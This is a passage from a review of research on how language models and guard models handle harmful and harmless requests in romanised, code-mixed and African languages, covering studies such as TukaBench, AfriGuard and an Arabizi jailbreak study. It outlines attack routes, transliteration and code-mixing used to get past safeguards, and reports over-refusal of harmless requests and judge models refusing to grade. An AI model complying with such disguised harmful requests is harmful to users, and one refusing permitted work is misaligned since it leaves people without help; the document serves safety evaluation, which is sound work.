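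The compliance figures are less reliable than those for appropriate answers. The two judges agreed on whether an answer was appropriate in 81.9% of cases, but on whether it complied in only 48.2%, largely because they treated partial answers differently. The figures also count minor or ambiguous help as compliance. Depending on the model and the form, 5% to 22% of the answers to Harmful and Severe prompts gave help that was material or directly usable.

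Romanisation reduced the share of appropriate answers mainly on translated prompts. On the 63 prompts from MultiJail, a translated set from 2023, the share fell from 83.3% to 64.0%. On the 108 prompts from BanglaSafe, which Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) designed around harms in Bangladesh for *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, it barely changed, from 53.9% to 53.1%. The models already did badly on the BanglaSafe prompts in Bangla script, so the subject of a request can matter more than its spelling. With so few prompts, the exact figures are uncertain.

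### Guard models and a small classifier

A guard model could make up for the main model's failures, but PolyGuard and IndicGuard have the same weakness. Both catch about two-thirds of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script but well under half in Latin letters. On Severe prompts, IndicGuard's detection rate falls from 83.6% to 48.5%. Llama Guard 3 passes fewer unsafe prompts when they are romanised, but it also flags 19.8% of the Safe prompts in Latin letters, up from 1.0% in Bangla script. Most of those prompts are product complaints, so a shop using this guard model could block many customers who type Bangla in Latin letters.

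Kabir and colleagues calculated what would happen if each guard model screened the prompts before the six language models answered. In Bangla script, IndicGuard would cut average harmful compliance from 35.8% to 16.5%, and PolyGuard would cut it to 19.6%. For romanised prompts, both would leave it at about 22.5%. In Bangla script, the two guard models would also block more than 60% of the Offensive prompts, which the main model should normally answer. Using each language model's own labels as a filter would not require a second model, but would reduce harmful compliance by only about five points.

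The BanglaShield classifier did far better on this test. It has 237 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with 31 billion for Gemma 4. Kabir and colleagues built it by training MuRIL, an existing model for Indian languages, on 7,172 prompts in all three forms. Its macro-F1 over the four labels, out of 100, is 87.8 in Bangla script, 88.3 in the code-mixed form and 84.4 in Latin letters. The best language model on each form scored between 41.6 and 43.9.

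They also trained versions of the classifier on one form at a time. The table gives macro-F1:

| Training data | Tested in Bangla script | Tested on code-mixed | Tested on romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script only | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Code-mixed only | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised only | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training the classifier on Bangla-script prompts carried over fairly well to code-mixed ones, and vice versa, but neither carried over to romanised prompts. This is probably because a code-mixed prompt keeps about 60% of its words unchanged, so a classifier that has learned which Bangla words signal danger will still find many of them. A romanised prompt contains none of the same characters, so the classifier receives different tokens throughout. MuRIL's original training included pairs of native and romanised text, but this helped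 too little without romanised examples of what counts as harmful. A developer who adds Bangla-script examples to a safety dataset therefore can't assume that they also cover romanised Bangla.

#### What the classifier's score leaves open

The training and test prompts come from the same six sources. Kabir and colleagues kept duplicates and parallel versions of a prompt on the same side of the split, so no test item appeared in training, but the classifier could still learn each source's writing style and labelling patterns. Most of the Safe items are reworded product complaints that nobody checked by hand, and the classifier labelled all of these correctly in all three forms. It might do much worse on harmless questions that are harder to classify or on romanised messages from real users.

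The labels also favour the classifier. Simple rules convert each source's categories into the four levels, so every prompt in the XSafety dataset's mental health category counts as Harmful. If one of these prompts only asks for emotional support, a language model that labels it Safe is marked wrong. The classifier could learn these rules from thousands of examples, while the language models got only the names of the four levels. This difference probably explains some of the 40-point gap between the classifier and the language models.

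Wrong labels could also inflate the 47.0% pass rate for unsafe prompts in Bangla script. They can't alone explain the rise to 63.4%, because every prompt keeps its label in all three forms. Bad romanisation could explain part of the rise, since no Bangla speaker checked the converted text. Gemma 4's stable results suggest that most of the text was readable, though the romaniser's relation to Gemma weakens this evidence. The comparison between forms is therefore stronger evidence than either the absolute rates or the classifier's near-perfect score. A natural next test would use messages that Bangla speakers typed themselves, from sources outside the training data.

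### Hinglish and other mixed writing

Das, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *Indi-RomCoM*, tested text closer to everyday typing, with both the Indian language and the English in Latin letters. They rewrote 700 items from seven tasks, ranging from arithmetic to detecting toxic text, to mix English with Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at three levels of mixing. Accuracy fell for most of the 19 models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.7% in English and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed text. Mistral-3B, a much smaller model, fell from 37.2% to 19.7%.

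Toxicity detection was among the weakest tasks, with most models scoring below 50%. Guessing would score about 50%, because the only two labels, toxic and non-toxic, are roughly balanced. Scores below that suggest a problem besides poor judgement. The scoring requires an exact match, so a model that recognised an insult but gave its label in the wrong form would get no credit. Low scores on mixed text also don't show that mixing is the cause, because a model may do badly on the same task in English. The results do show that developers should check these models before using them to filter mixed text.

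The published results also seem to contain an error. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical figures in every column, to the decimal, for both accuracy and how often they switch to English, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The general drop in accuracy does not depend on those three models, but the ranking of the smaller models is doubtful. The mixed text is also artificial. Bilingual annotators checked samples of it for naturalness, but the project had only four, and Das and colleagues acknowledge that such text may miss the looser spelling and mixing within words found in real messages.

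False answers are another way in which a model can fail someone who writes in Hinglish. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, gave three small open models a passage and a question about it, and counted an answer as faithful if it shared enough words with the reference answer:

| Model | English | Hindi | Hinglish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
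| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | 3.3% | 5.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.9% | under 1% | under 1% |

All three models did far worse in Hinglish than in English, but no worse than in Hindi, so mixing does not explain the difference. Singh's Hinglish is Hindi with some content words replaced by English ones from a dictionary, which keeps it close to Hindi. The size of the gap is also doubtful, because the scoring would count a correct answer in English as false if it shared no words with the Hindi reference. The Hindi and Hinglish sets also include about a thousand questions from a dataset that the English set doesn't use. A model that really got 99% of such questions wrong would be useless in Hindi, so scoring errors probably explain some of the failures.

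In his main experiment, Singh trained simple classifiers to detect false answers from the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The classifiers he trained on Hindi still worked on Hinglish, with AUCs between 0.94 and 0.99, while those he trained on English reached 0.88 to 0.94. This fits the Bangla result, where training on the native script carried over to mixed text that kept much of that script, but it doesn't show that the classifiers would work on romanised Hindi.

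Attack research on Hinglish is weak evidence of how models respond to ordinary use. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, report harmful compliance rates of up to 99% in older models. Rates that high occurred only when prompts included added text meant to defeat the safeguards, and that text worked just as well in English. Attackers also misspell words deliberately to get past filters, which people writing everyday Hinglish usually have no reason to do.

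### Arabizi and the problem of comprehension

An earlier study of Arabizi shows how much of the apparent safety can be confusion. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, translated 520 harmful English requests into standard Arabic and converted them letter by letter into Arabizi, with and without digits. They sent all the versions to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet and read the answers themselves. These are GPT-4's results, in percent of requests:

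| Form | Refused | Misunderstood | Translated or converted the request | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 95.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Arabizi with digits | 17.1 | 61.0 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Arabizi without digits | 32.3 | 46.4 | 11.2 | 10.2 |

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers almost as rarely in Arabizi with digits as in standard Arabic, but its refusals fell from 95% to 17% and it misunderstood most of the requests. Among refusals and unsafe answers only, the unsafe share was about 3% in standard Arabic, 17% in Arabizi with digits and 24% in Arabizi without digits. GPT-4 understood more of the requests without digits and also gave more unsafe answers to them. Claude 3 Sonnet followed the same pattern at lower rates. Its unsafe answers rose from 0.2% in standard Arabic to 1.9% in Arabizi with digits and 4.6% without, while it misunderstood 52% of the requests with digits and 33%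 of those without.

The conversion probably made the text harder to read than real Arabizi. Arabic script normally leaves out short vowels, and so does a letter-by-letter conversion, but people who write Arabizi often add them. Both models are also long out of date, so the 2024 figures can't show how current models respond to Arabizi.

A more recent project found similar confusion in Tiny Aya, a small open model built for many languages. *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, a Cohere Labs post, describes how a volunteer team sent the model harmful prompts that mix English with Hindi or Romanian. In about 30% of cases, the model neither refused nor clearly complied. It replied in the wrong language, treated the prompt as a translation exercise or produced incoherent text. A test with only two categories, safe and unsafe, would have rated the model 96% safe, although it refused only 66% of the prompts.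 The team does not know whether a more capable version would refuse the remaining requests or answer them. The work is at an early stage, and the post does not break this result down by language pair.

### A test in which romanisation lowers the success rate

One large study, *IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, EACL 2026), seems to contradict the Bangla results. It tested 12 models in 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Urdu. When the models had to answer in a fixed format, attacks succeeded on average 75.5% of the time in native script, 41.6% in Latin letters and 48.8% when lines in the two scripts alternated or were combined. The rate was lower in Latin letters than in native script for every language, with differences ranging from 23 points in Tamil to 43 in Urdu.

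Pattnayak and Chowdhuri's comparison between scripts uses harmless tasks based on Wikipedia text, surrounded by instructions typical of attacks. The model had to return a short structured record stating whether it would comply, refuse or abstain, and why. An attack counted as successful if the model said it would comply, so a lower success rate mostly means that the model agreed to fewer harmless tasks that came in suspicious wording. It does not show that romanised requests drew harmful help less often.

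The fixed format can also lower the rate without any increase in caution. If a model breaks the format, the scoring program counts its answer as abstaining. Take an invented example with 100 prompts:

| | Complied | Refused | Broke the format | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native script | 76 | 14 | 10 | 76% |
| Romanised | 42 | 14 | 44 | 42% |

The success rate falls by 34 points, about as much as in the study, even though the refusal rate does not change. Format errors are more likely when a model has trouble reading the input, because it may fail to distinguish the format instructions from the task in a long prompt.

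Format errors are probably not the whole explanation. Llama 3.3 70B returned a valid record for 95.6% of the main test prompts, yet its success rate still fell by 42.5 points under romanisation. Unless its format errors were concentrated in the romanised prompts, it must often have refused or abstained. The format may encourage this by offering refusal as an option every time. GPT-4o refused 65.4% of plain harmless tasks in the fixed format and none in free text. A model that already refuses this often may do so even more when it only partly understands the text.

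In free text, the success rate was above 93% for every model. This is mostly desirable because the tasks were harmless, but it leaves little room to measure an effect of script. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri describe one harmful request in Odia, an eastern Indian language, that several models answered when it was written in native script but often refused when it was written in Latin letters. Romanisation may therefore sometimes make a model safer, but their main comparison can't show how often this happens. Both that comparison and the Bangla study found that many models handle romanised text differently from the same text in native script. In the Bangla study, too, the two models that understood least gave the fewest harmful answers.

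Some models' results hardly changed between scripts. For Sarvam 1, a model trained for Indian languages, the success rate stayed near 96% in both, but the model broke the format in more than 80% of the main test prompts, so its figures are hard to interpret. The romanised text came from a standard conversion program, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri note that it may not capture the irregular spelling of real users.

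### When the style changes too

People who switch to mixed or romanised writing often change their tone as well. They may write formal Bangla to an office and Banglish, a casual mixture of Bangla and English, to a friend. Islam and colleagues tested such differences in style with 879 prompts and 18 models. A machine judge sorted the answers into refusals, safe general information, partly harmful answers and harmful ones:

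| Style of the prompt | Partly harmful or harmful (%) | Harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question in English | 50.4 | 18.7 |
| English, with the user posing as a researcher | 53.4 | 20.8 |
| Formal Bangla, as in a newspaper report | 63.3 | 13.5 |
| Official Bangla, as in a case file | 55.7 | 14.0 |
| Casual Banglish, as in a plea to a friend | 45.8 | 7.7 |

Banglish was the safest of the five by either measure. Formal Bangla was the worst if partly harmful answers count, but it drew fewer fully harmful answers than English did. Islam and colleagues examined 200 of the unsafe answers to formal prompts, and 194 were written as news articles that included harmful details. The models seem to have treated the prompt as a request for journalism.

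Islam and colleagues attribute the 17-point difference between formal Bangla and Banglish to writing style, but their prompts also change the situation. The formal version asks for an investigative report, while the Banglish version asks for help with a personal problem or an emergency. A model could respond differently to those two situations even if both were in standard English. The same problem affects the 13-point gap between English and formal Bangla, since the English prompt is a direct question and the formal Bangla prompt is a news assignment.

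The Banglish prompts are also not romanised. Only about 8% of the letters in a typical one are Latin, compared with 3% in formal Bangla, so the low rate for Banglish can't show that typing in Latin letters is safer. The set includes no harmless prompts, so some of the apparent safety of Banglish could be over-refusal.

The judging makes the absolute rates somewhat uncertain. Two human annotators often disagreed about where a partly harmful answer becomes a harmful one, and Claude Opus 4.7, the judge, also generated most of the prompts, although Bangla speakers reviewed every line. On the 309 prompts written by a Bangla speaker, 47.6% of answers overall were partly harmful or harmful, compared with 56.9% on the generated prompts. To separate the effect of tone from that of spelling, a researcher could write the casual plea for help in Latin letters without changing its wording.

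## Tests written for African languages

Translated tests may miss how models handle requests about local people, places and institutions. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of language and subject matter in seven African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili, Yoruba and isiXhosa. The models they tested refused harmful requests less often in these languages than in English. Deflections (answers that neither help nor refuse) replaced most of the missing refusals, and harmful compliance replaced few. However, a machine judge classified the answers, and native speakers often disagreed with it.

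### Translated, adapted and local prompts

TukaBench has 986 prompts per language, in five sets:

| Set | Prompts | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | Requests from JailbreakBench, a standard English test |
| Translated, harmless | 100 | Harmless counterparts from the same test |
| Adapted | 100 | The harmful requests, rewritten around African names and institutions |
| Local | 343 | New harmful requests by writers in Nigeria |
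| Mixed | 343 | The local requests in a mixture of English and the African language (not in isiXhosa) |

Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each prompt. In the adapted and local sets, they also changed details to suit the country, such as replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in the Swahili prompts. Physical harm and fraud, including mob justice and mobile-money scams, make up 59% of the local set.

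The machine judge, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as jailbroken (harmful compliance), refused or deflected. These are the averages for 16 models on the first three harmful sets, in percent:

| | Harmful compliance | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.8 | 78.1 | 6.1 |
| Six African languages, without isiXhosa | 17.2 | 62.7 | 20.1 |

Out of 100 harmful requests, the models refused about 15 fewer in the African languages. They deflected 14 more and gave harmful answers to only one or two more. A plain average of the 16 models' listed rates puts harmful compliance in the African languages at 16.7%, which makes the rise even smaller. If deflections are left out, the harmful share of the remaining responses rises from 17% to 22%.

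Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent 14 harmful prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of them in English and between 35% and 55% in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Because the test reports only refusals, it doesn't show how many of the other answers were harmful rather than confused.

### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models (figures in percent):

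| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Grok-3 | 32.8 | 31.5 | 7.8 | 22.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.1 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
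| Gemma 4 31B | 15.4 | 16.6 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, comply with harmful requests at similar rates in English, but Haiku's rate more than doubles in the African languages while Opus's falls. On the translated prompts, Haiku gave harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 58% in Yoruba. The other 15 models average about 16% in both English and the African languages. A company that chose Haiku because it did well in English could expose its Yoruba-speaking users to a risk that the overall average doesn't reflect.

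Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of harmful compliance but deflected 44% of the African-language requests. It also deflected 22% of the English requests, probably not because it misunderstood them. The judge had to classify any "irrelevant, incomplete, or evasive" answer as deflected, which could include answers that steer the user towards something harmless without openly refusing. A deflection therefore does not always mean that the model failed to understand the request.

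GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3 comply with fewer harmful prompts and deflect less overall than GPT-4o and Grok-3. But Gemma 4 deflects more than Gemma 3 in the African languages and complies slightly more often, which contradicts Akinode and colleagues' conclusion that newer model generations are consistently safer. Better comprehension can also turn deflections into harmful answers. On the local Amharic prompts, deflection fell from 50.1% with Grok-3 to 27.4% with Grok-4.3, while harmful compliance rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

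The gap between languages can also widen when someone tries to defeat the safeguards. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 1% of the translated requests in English and about 3% in the seven African languages. Under an automated attack, the rates were 5% and 24%.

### Local subjects, script and mixing

For nine of the models, Akinode and colleagues give results for each set separately. Averaging them, again without isiXhosa, gives these rates in percent:

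| Set | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8 | 15.3 | 1.8 | 9.8 |
| Adapted | 17.0 | 20.5 | 7.0 | 19.6 |
| Local | 22.5 | 20.0 | 7.7 | 22.9 |

Models complied with harmful requests more often when the prompts covered local subjects, as Gaikwad expected when he called his translated test a lower bound. But the rate rose much more in English than in the African languages. On translated prompts, the rate in African languages was nearly three times the English rate, while on local prompts it was slightly lower than the English rate. A translation-only test may therefore underestimate how often models give harmful answers to realistic requests in Africa, and overestimate how much of the problem comes from the language.

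The sets are not strictly comparable, because adapting a prompt can change what it asks for. One original prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams. The adapted version asks what tactics schools use to cheat in two national exams in Uganda, which a journalist or a parent might also want to know. The local set is also harder by design, because the team screened its prompts with GPT-5.2 and dropped those that the model readily refused.

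Amharic, the only language of the seven with its own script, had much more deflection on the local prompts than Hausa, which has a similar amount of digital text. The nine models deflected about 7% of translated prompts in Amharic and 9% in Hausa, 22% and 18% of adapted prompts, and 37% and 17% of local ones. Akinode and colleagues suspect the script, because models break Amharic text into many more tokens than text in Latin letters. But this should increase deflection in all three sets, so it may not be the main cause. The way the prompts were moved from a Nigerian to an Ethiopian setting might explain more of the difference, though nobody has tested this.

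Mixing in English usually helped the models understand. In the six languages with a mixed set, deflection fell for ten of the 12 models with complete results. Harmful compliance fell for eight and rose for four, mostly by small amounts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't among the 12, deflection fell from 29% to 14% and harmful compliance from 29% to 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the large exception. Its deflection fell by 51 percentage points, but its harmful compliance rose from about 3% to 27%. Its low compliance in the unmixed languages seems to have depended on not engaging with the request.

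### Harmless requests

The harmless set contains requests that sound like the harmful ones, such as asking how to get an edge in online exams. Models should answer these. The table gives the results in percent, with the African figures again averaged over six languages:

| Model | Helped, English | Helped, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
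| GPT-4o | 42 | 32 | 45 | 41 | 13 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 24 | 72 | 59 | 12 | 17 |
| Grok-3 | 51 | 37 | 32 | 31 | 17 | 32 |
| Grok-4.3 | 41 | 41 | 52 | 44 | 7 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 38 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38 | 30 | 46 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 41 | 30 | 46 | 38 | 13 | 32 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 41 | 28 | 48 | 39 | 11 | 32 |
| **Average** | **40** | **33** | **48** | **40** | **13** | **28** |

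Over-refusal was common in every language tested and, on average, somewhat more common in English. Speakers of the African languages still got less help, because deflection was more than twice as common as in English. An irrelevant answer to a harmless question in Yoruba is no more useful than a refusal, and the person asking may not realise that the model misinterpreted the question.

In the African languages, GPT-5.2 refused 93% of the translated harmful requests but also 59% of their harmless counterparts. Claude Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer of the harmful requests (89%) and far fewer of the harmless ones (42%).

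The absolute refusal rates may be too high. GPT-5.2's 72% rate in English is surprising, even for harmless requests that sound suspicious. The judge's published instructions describe every request as harmful and have no class for a helpful answer to a harmless one. If GPT-4.1 judged these answers with the same instructions, it may have mislabelled many of them. Native speakers checked only answers to harmful requests.

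### Machine judges and native speakers

For that check, three native speakers per language labelled five models' answers to 50 harmful prompts, 1,500 answers in all. The majority label served as the reference, and 85 answers on which all three speakers disagreed were left out when measuring agreement. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of answers on which each machine judge agreed with the speakers, and the last three give the speakers' own labels:

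| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 | Harmful | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 29.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 |
| Hausa | 69.5 | 75.7 | 73.6 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 9.6 |
| Chichewa | 66.1 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 41.6 | 36.4 | 22.0 |
| Yoruba | 60.6 | 67.3 | 69.0 | 34.4 | 26.8 | 38.8 |
| Igbo | 57.8 | 64.7 | 67.1 | 22.0 | 26.8 | 51.2 |
| Amharic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 21.6 | 15.2 | 63.2 |

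GPT-4.1 agreed with the speakers on about 80% of Swahili answers and 57% of Amharic answers. The other two judges did only slightly better on average. Some answers are hard for anyone to classify, particularly in Amharic, where the three speakers chose three different labels for 14% of answers.

Overall, the speakers judged more answers harmful than GPT-4.1 did. They labelled 33% of these five models' answers harmful and 35% refusals, while GPT-4.1's figures for the same models in the full test were about 18% and 66%. The 50 prompts may be harder than the rest, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the speakers judged 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, while GPT-4.1's average for that model was no higher than 13% on any of the three sets.

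This makes the small rise in harmful compliance, from 15.8% to 17.2%, very uncertain. The human check did not cover English, where GPT-4.1 is probably more accurate. If GPT-4.1 wrongly counts harmful answers as refusals mainly in the African languages, its figures understate the gap. By its count, the five models gave harmful answers to about 18% of English requests, and the speakers' 33% would be nearly twice that. This comparison mixes different prompts and graders, so it can't replace the published figures, but it is a good reason to doubt that the models are almost as safe in Yoruba as in English. Small differences between prompt sets or languages are equally doubtful. The ranking of the models is more reliable, since the speakers and GPT-4.1 put the five in almost the same order.

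One likely cause is that GPT-4.1 handles these languages less well. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) gives its average score across seven language tasks as 81.0 in English and 67.0 in 14 African languages. Machine judges can do well in languages with more data. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), agreement between a machine judge and native speakers on whether answers were safe or unsafe was 0.84 in Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That test had only two labels, which makes agreement easier than with three.

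Few studies use language models to judge safety in multilingual or low-resource settings. A literature survey, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), found 650 computational linguistics papers that mention using models as judges. Only 33 of them do so in multilingual or low-resource work, and four of those 33 deal with safety or toxicity. Most of the 33 rely on a single judge.

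### Guard models that miss harm or over-flag

TukaBench tests chatbots, while *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) also tests the guard models that might screen requests to them. AfriGuard covers Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu, with about 2,000 prompts in each. Every scenario has two harmless and two harmful prompts, so a guard model can't succeed just by recognising a sensitive subject. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as a refugee agency in the Congolese city of Goma. A harmless prompt asks how to register a charity there, and a harmful one asks for a fraudulent appeal for donations.

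Grok 3 wrote the scenarios, prompts and model answers in English. Google Translate translated them into the African languages, and native speakers checked and corrected the translations. The team used a model partly to spare people repeated exposure to harmful text, and chose Grok 3 after other models refused to write about sensitive topics. Three native speakers per language then labelled each English prompt as safe or unsafe, and all three agreed on 98.8% of prompts. Agreement was high partly because annotators in languages with lower agreement had to review their labels, but it also suggests that most of the prompts are easy to classify as safe or unsafe.

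Nearly half of the guard models still scored 53.1 or less out of 100 on weighted F1, an average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random labelling would score about 50, because half of the prompts are harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and DynaGuard tended to flag harmless ones, so the choice of guard model determines which error Hausa speakers are more likely to face. Larger guard models weren't necessarily better. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma outscored the 27-billion-parameter one.

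General-purpose models did better. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model with extra training in African languages, scored 90.6. But even the best models scored below 60 when they had to identify the kind of harm from ten categories. They did worst on ethical risks, such as manipulation that may be legal, and on systemic risks, such as sabotage of infrastructure. African policy papers emphasise both, but English safety tests seldom cover them.

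#### Guard models with locally grounded rules

An operator could also give a guard model its own rules. In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested this in ten African languages. They started with questions that 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other professionals in six African countries had written for a Google project. From each question, GPT-5 derived five to eight rules for how an assistant should respond in the country the question came from. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate translated everything.

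The guard model has to decide whether the assistant broke the rules. The table gives F1, out of 100, for some of the 15 models:

| Model | All in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
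| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B (general) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

About half of the conversations break the rules, so a guard model that flagged all of them would score about 67. Five of the eight guard models scored lower than that when both parts were in an African language. The first four in the table are built around fixed categories of harm, so a task based on supplied rules puts them at a disadvantage. But gpt-oss-safeguard is designed to follow an operator's rules, and the larger version's score still fell by 43 points.

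Most models designed to apply supplied rules, and most general models, did better when the rules stayed in English. An operator in Ghana might therefore get better results from English rules even when its users write in Twi. Poor translation of the rules could explain part of this benefit. In several languages, including Igbo and Yoruba, the translated rules scored much lower for quality than the translated conversations. Abdullahi and colleagues removed the worst items, but smaller errors may remain. The filtering left only 98 of 388 test items in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Chichewa, so the results describe the text that Google Translate handles best.

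Several general models beat most of the dedicated guards, which Abdullahi and colleagues call a "specialization paradox". The evidence on safety training is mixed. The guard version of gpt-oss scored higher than the general version at 20 billion parameters (78.3 against 75.4) but lower at 120 billion. The researchers also suggest that larger models are less prone to weakness in other languages, although both versions of the 120-billion model did worse than their 20-billion counterparts when everything was in an African language.

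### Incidental non-assistance

Azime and colleagues also had models answer the AfriGuard prompts. They call an answer "incidental non-assistance" if it gives no harmful help only because it is incoherent, irrelevant, incomplete or in the wrong language. Such answers resemble deflections, which TukaBench reports separately. AfriGuard gives them a low safety score, on the grounds that the model did not recognise the risk, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave harmful help.

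A machine judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each answer for how well it handled the risk and for the quality of its language. The scores run from 0 to 100:

| Model | Safety, African | Safety, English | Language, African | Language, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 77.4 | 46.3 | 73.8 |
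| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 35.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's safety score fell only two points outside English, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell 44. In English, the small models score fairly close to one another and not far behind Gemini 3.6 Flash, so an English test would miss most of the difference. Users of small open models, which are cheap to run, would face most of the risk.

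Llama 3.1 8B's language score of 8.4 also helps explain why two translated tests found such different rates of harmful compliance for it in Yoruba, since graders can class barely usable text in different ways. Human grading in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* supports this. Native speakers found that Llama 3.1 8B understood 8% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and sometimes just repeated the prompt. Qwen3 32B also understood 8%, and only 1% of its answers were harmful. GPT-4o mini understood 72%, and its harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. But comprehension does not have to make a model less safe, as Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and answered only 6% harmfully. Aya 101 understood just 28%, even though its developers trained it on Yoruba.

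Finding a machine judge for AfriGuard was difficult because some candidates' own safeguards interfered. Even after retries, Claude Fable 5 returned no judgment for 63% of the harmful prompts in English and 71% of those in African languages. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed on 5% and 36%, respectively. The team chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it almost always responded. However, it belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, the top-scoring model, and machine judges are known to favour their own output.

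The team showed reviewers the labels that GPT-5.6 Sol had assigned, and the reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of them in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. Agreement in TukaBench was lower, at 57% to 80%, but the two ranges are not directly comparable because TukaBench's annotators labelled the answers without seeing the judge's choice. People who are shown a label and asked whether it is right tend to accept it.

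### Training on African-language examples

To find out whether examples in African languages make small models safer, Azime and colleagues trained several on AfriGuard and a larger synthetic collection. One method used only prompts and suitable answers. The other added labels for safety and type of harm to each answer. These are the scores of two models in the African languages:

| Model | Training | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language |
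|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | None | 50.5 | 58.2 | 39.4 |
| | Prompts and answers | 73.9 | 47.8 | 55.0 |
| | With labels | 38.5 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Tiny Aya Earth | None | 50.3 | 44.0 | 35.3 |
| | Prompts and answers | 68.7 | 43.8 | 47.3 |
| | With labels | 66.4 | 42.6 | 46.0 |

Plain examples helped both AfriqueQwen3.5 4B and Tiny Aya. AfriqueQwen overtook the much larger Gemma 4 31B on safety, and many of its confused answers became proper refusals or redirections, but its score for cultural understanding fell by ten points. The added labels made AfriqueQwen worse on every measure and had little effect on Tiny Aya. A developer would have to test each model after training instead of assuming that a method that works for one will work for another.

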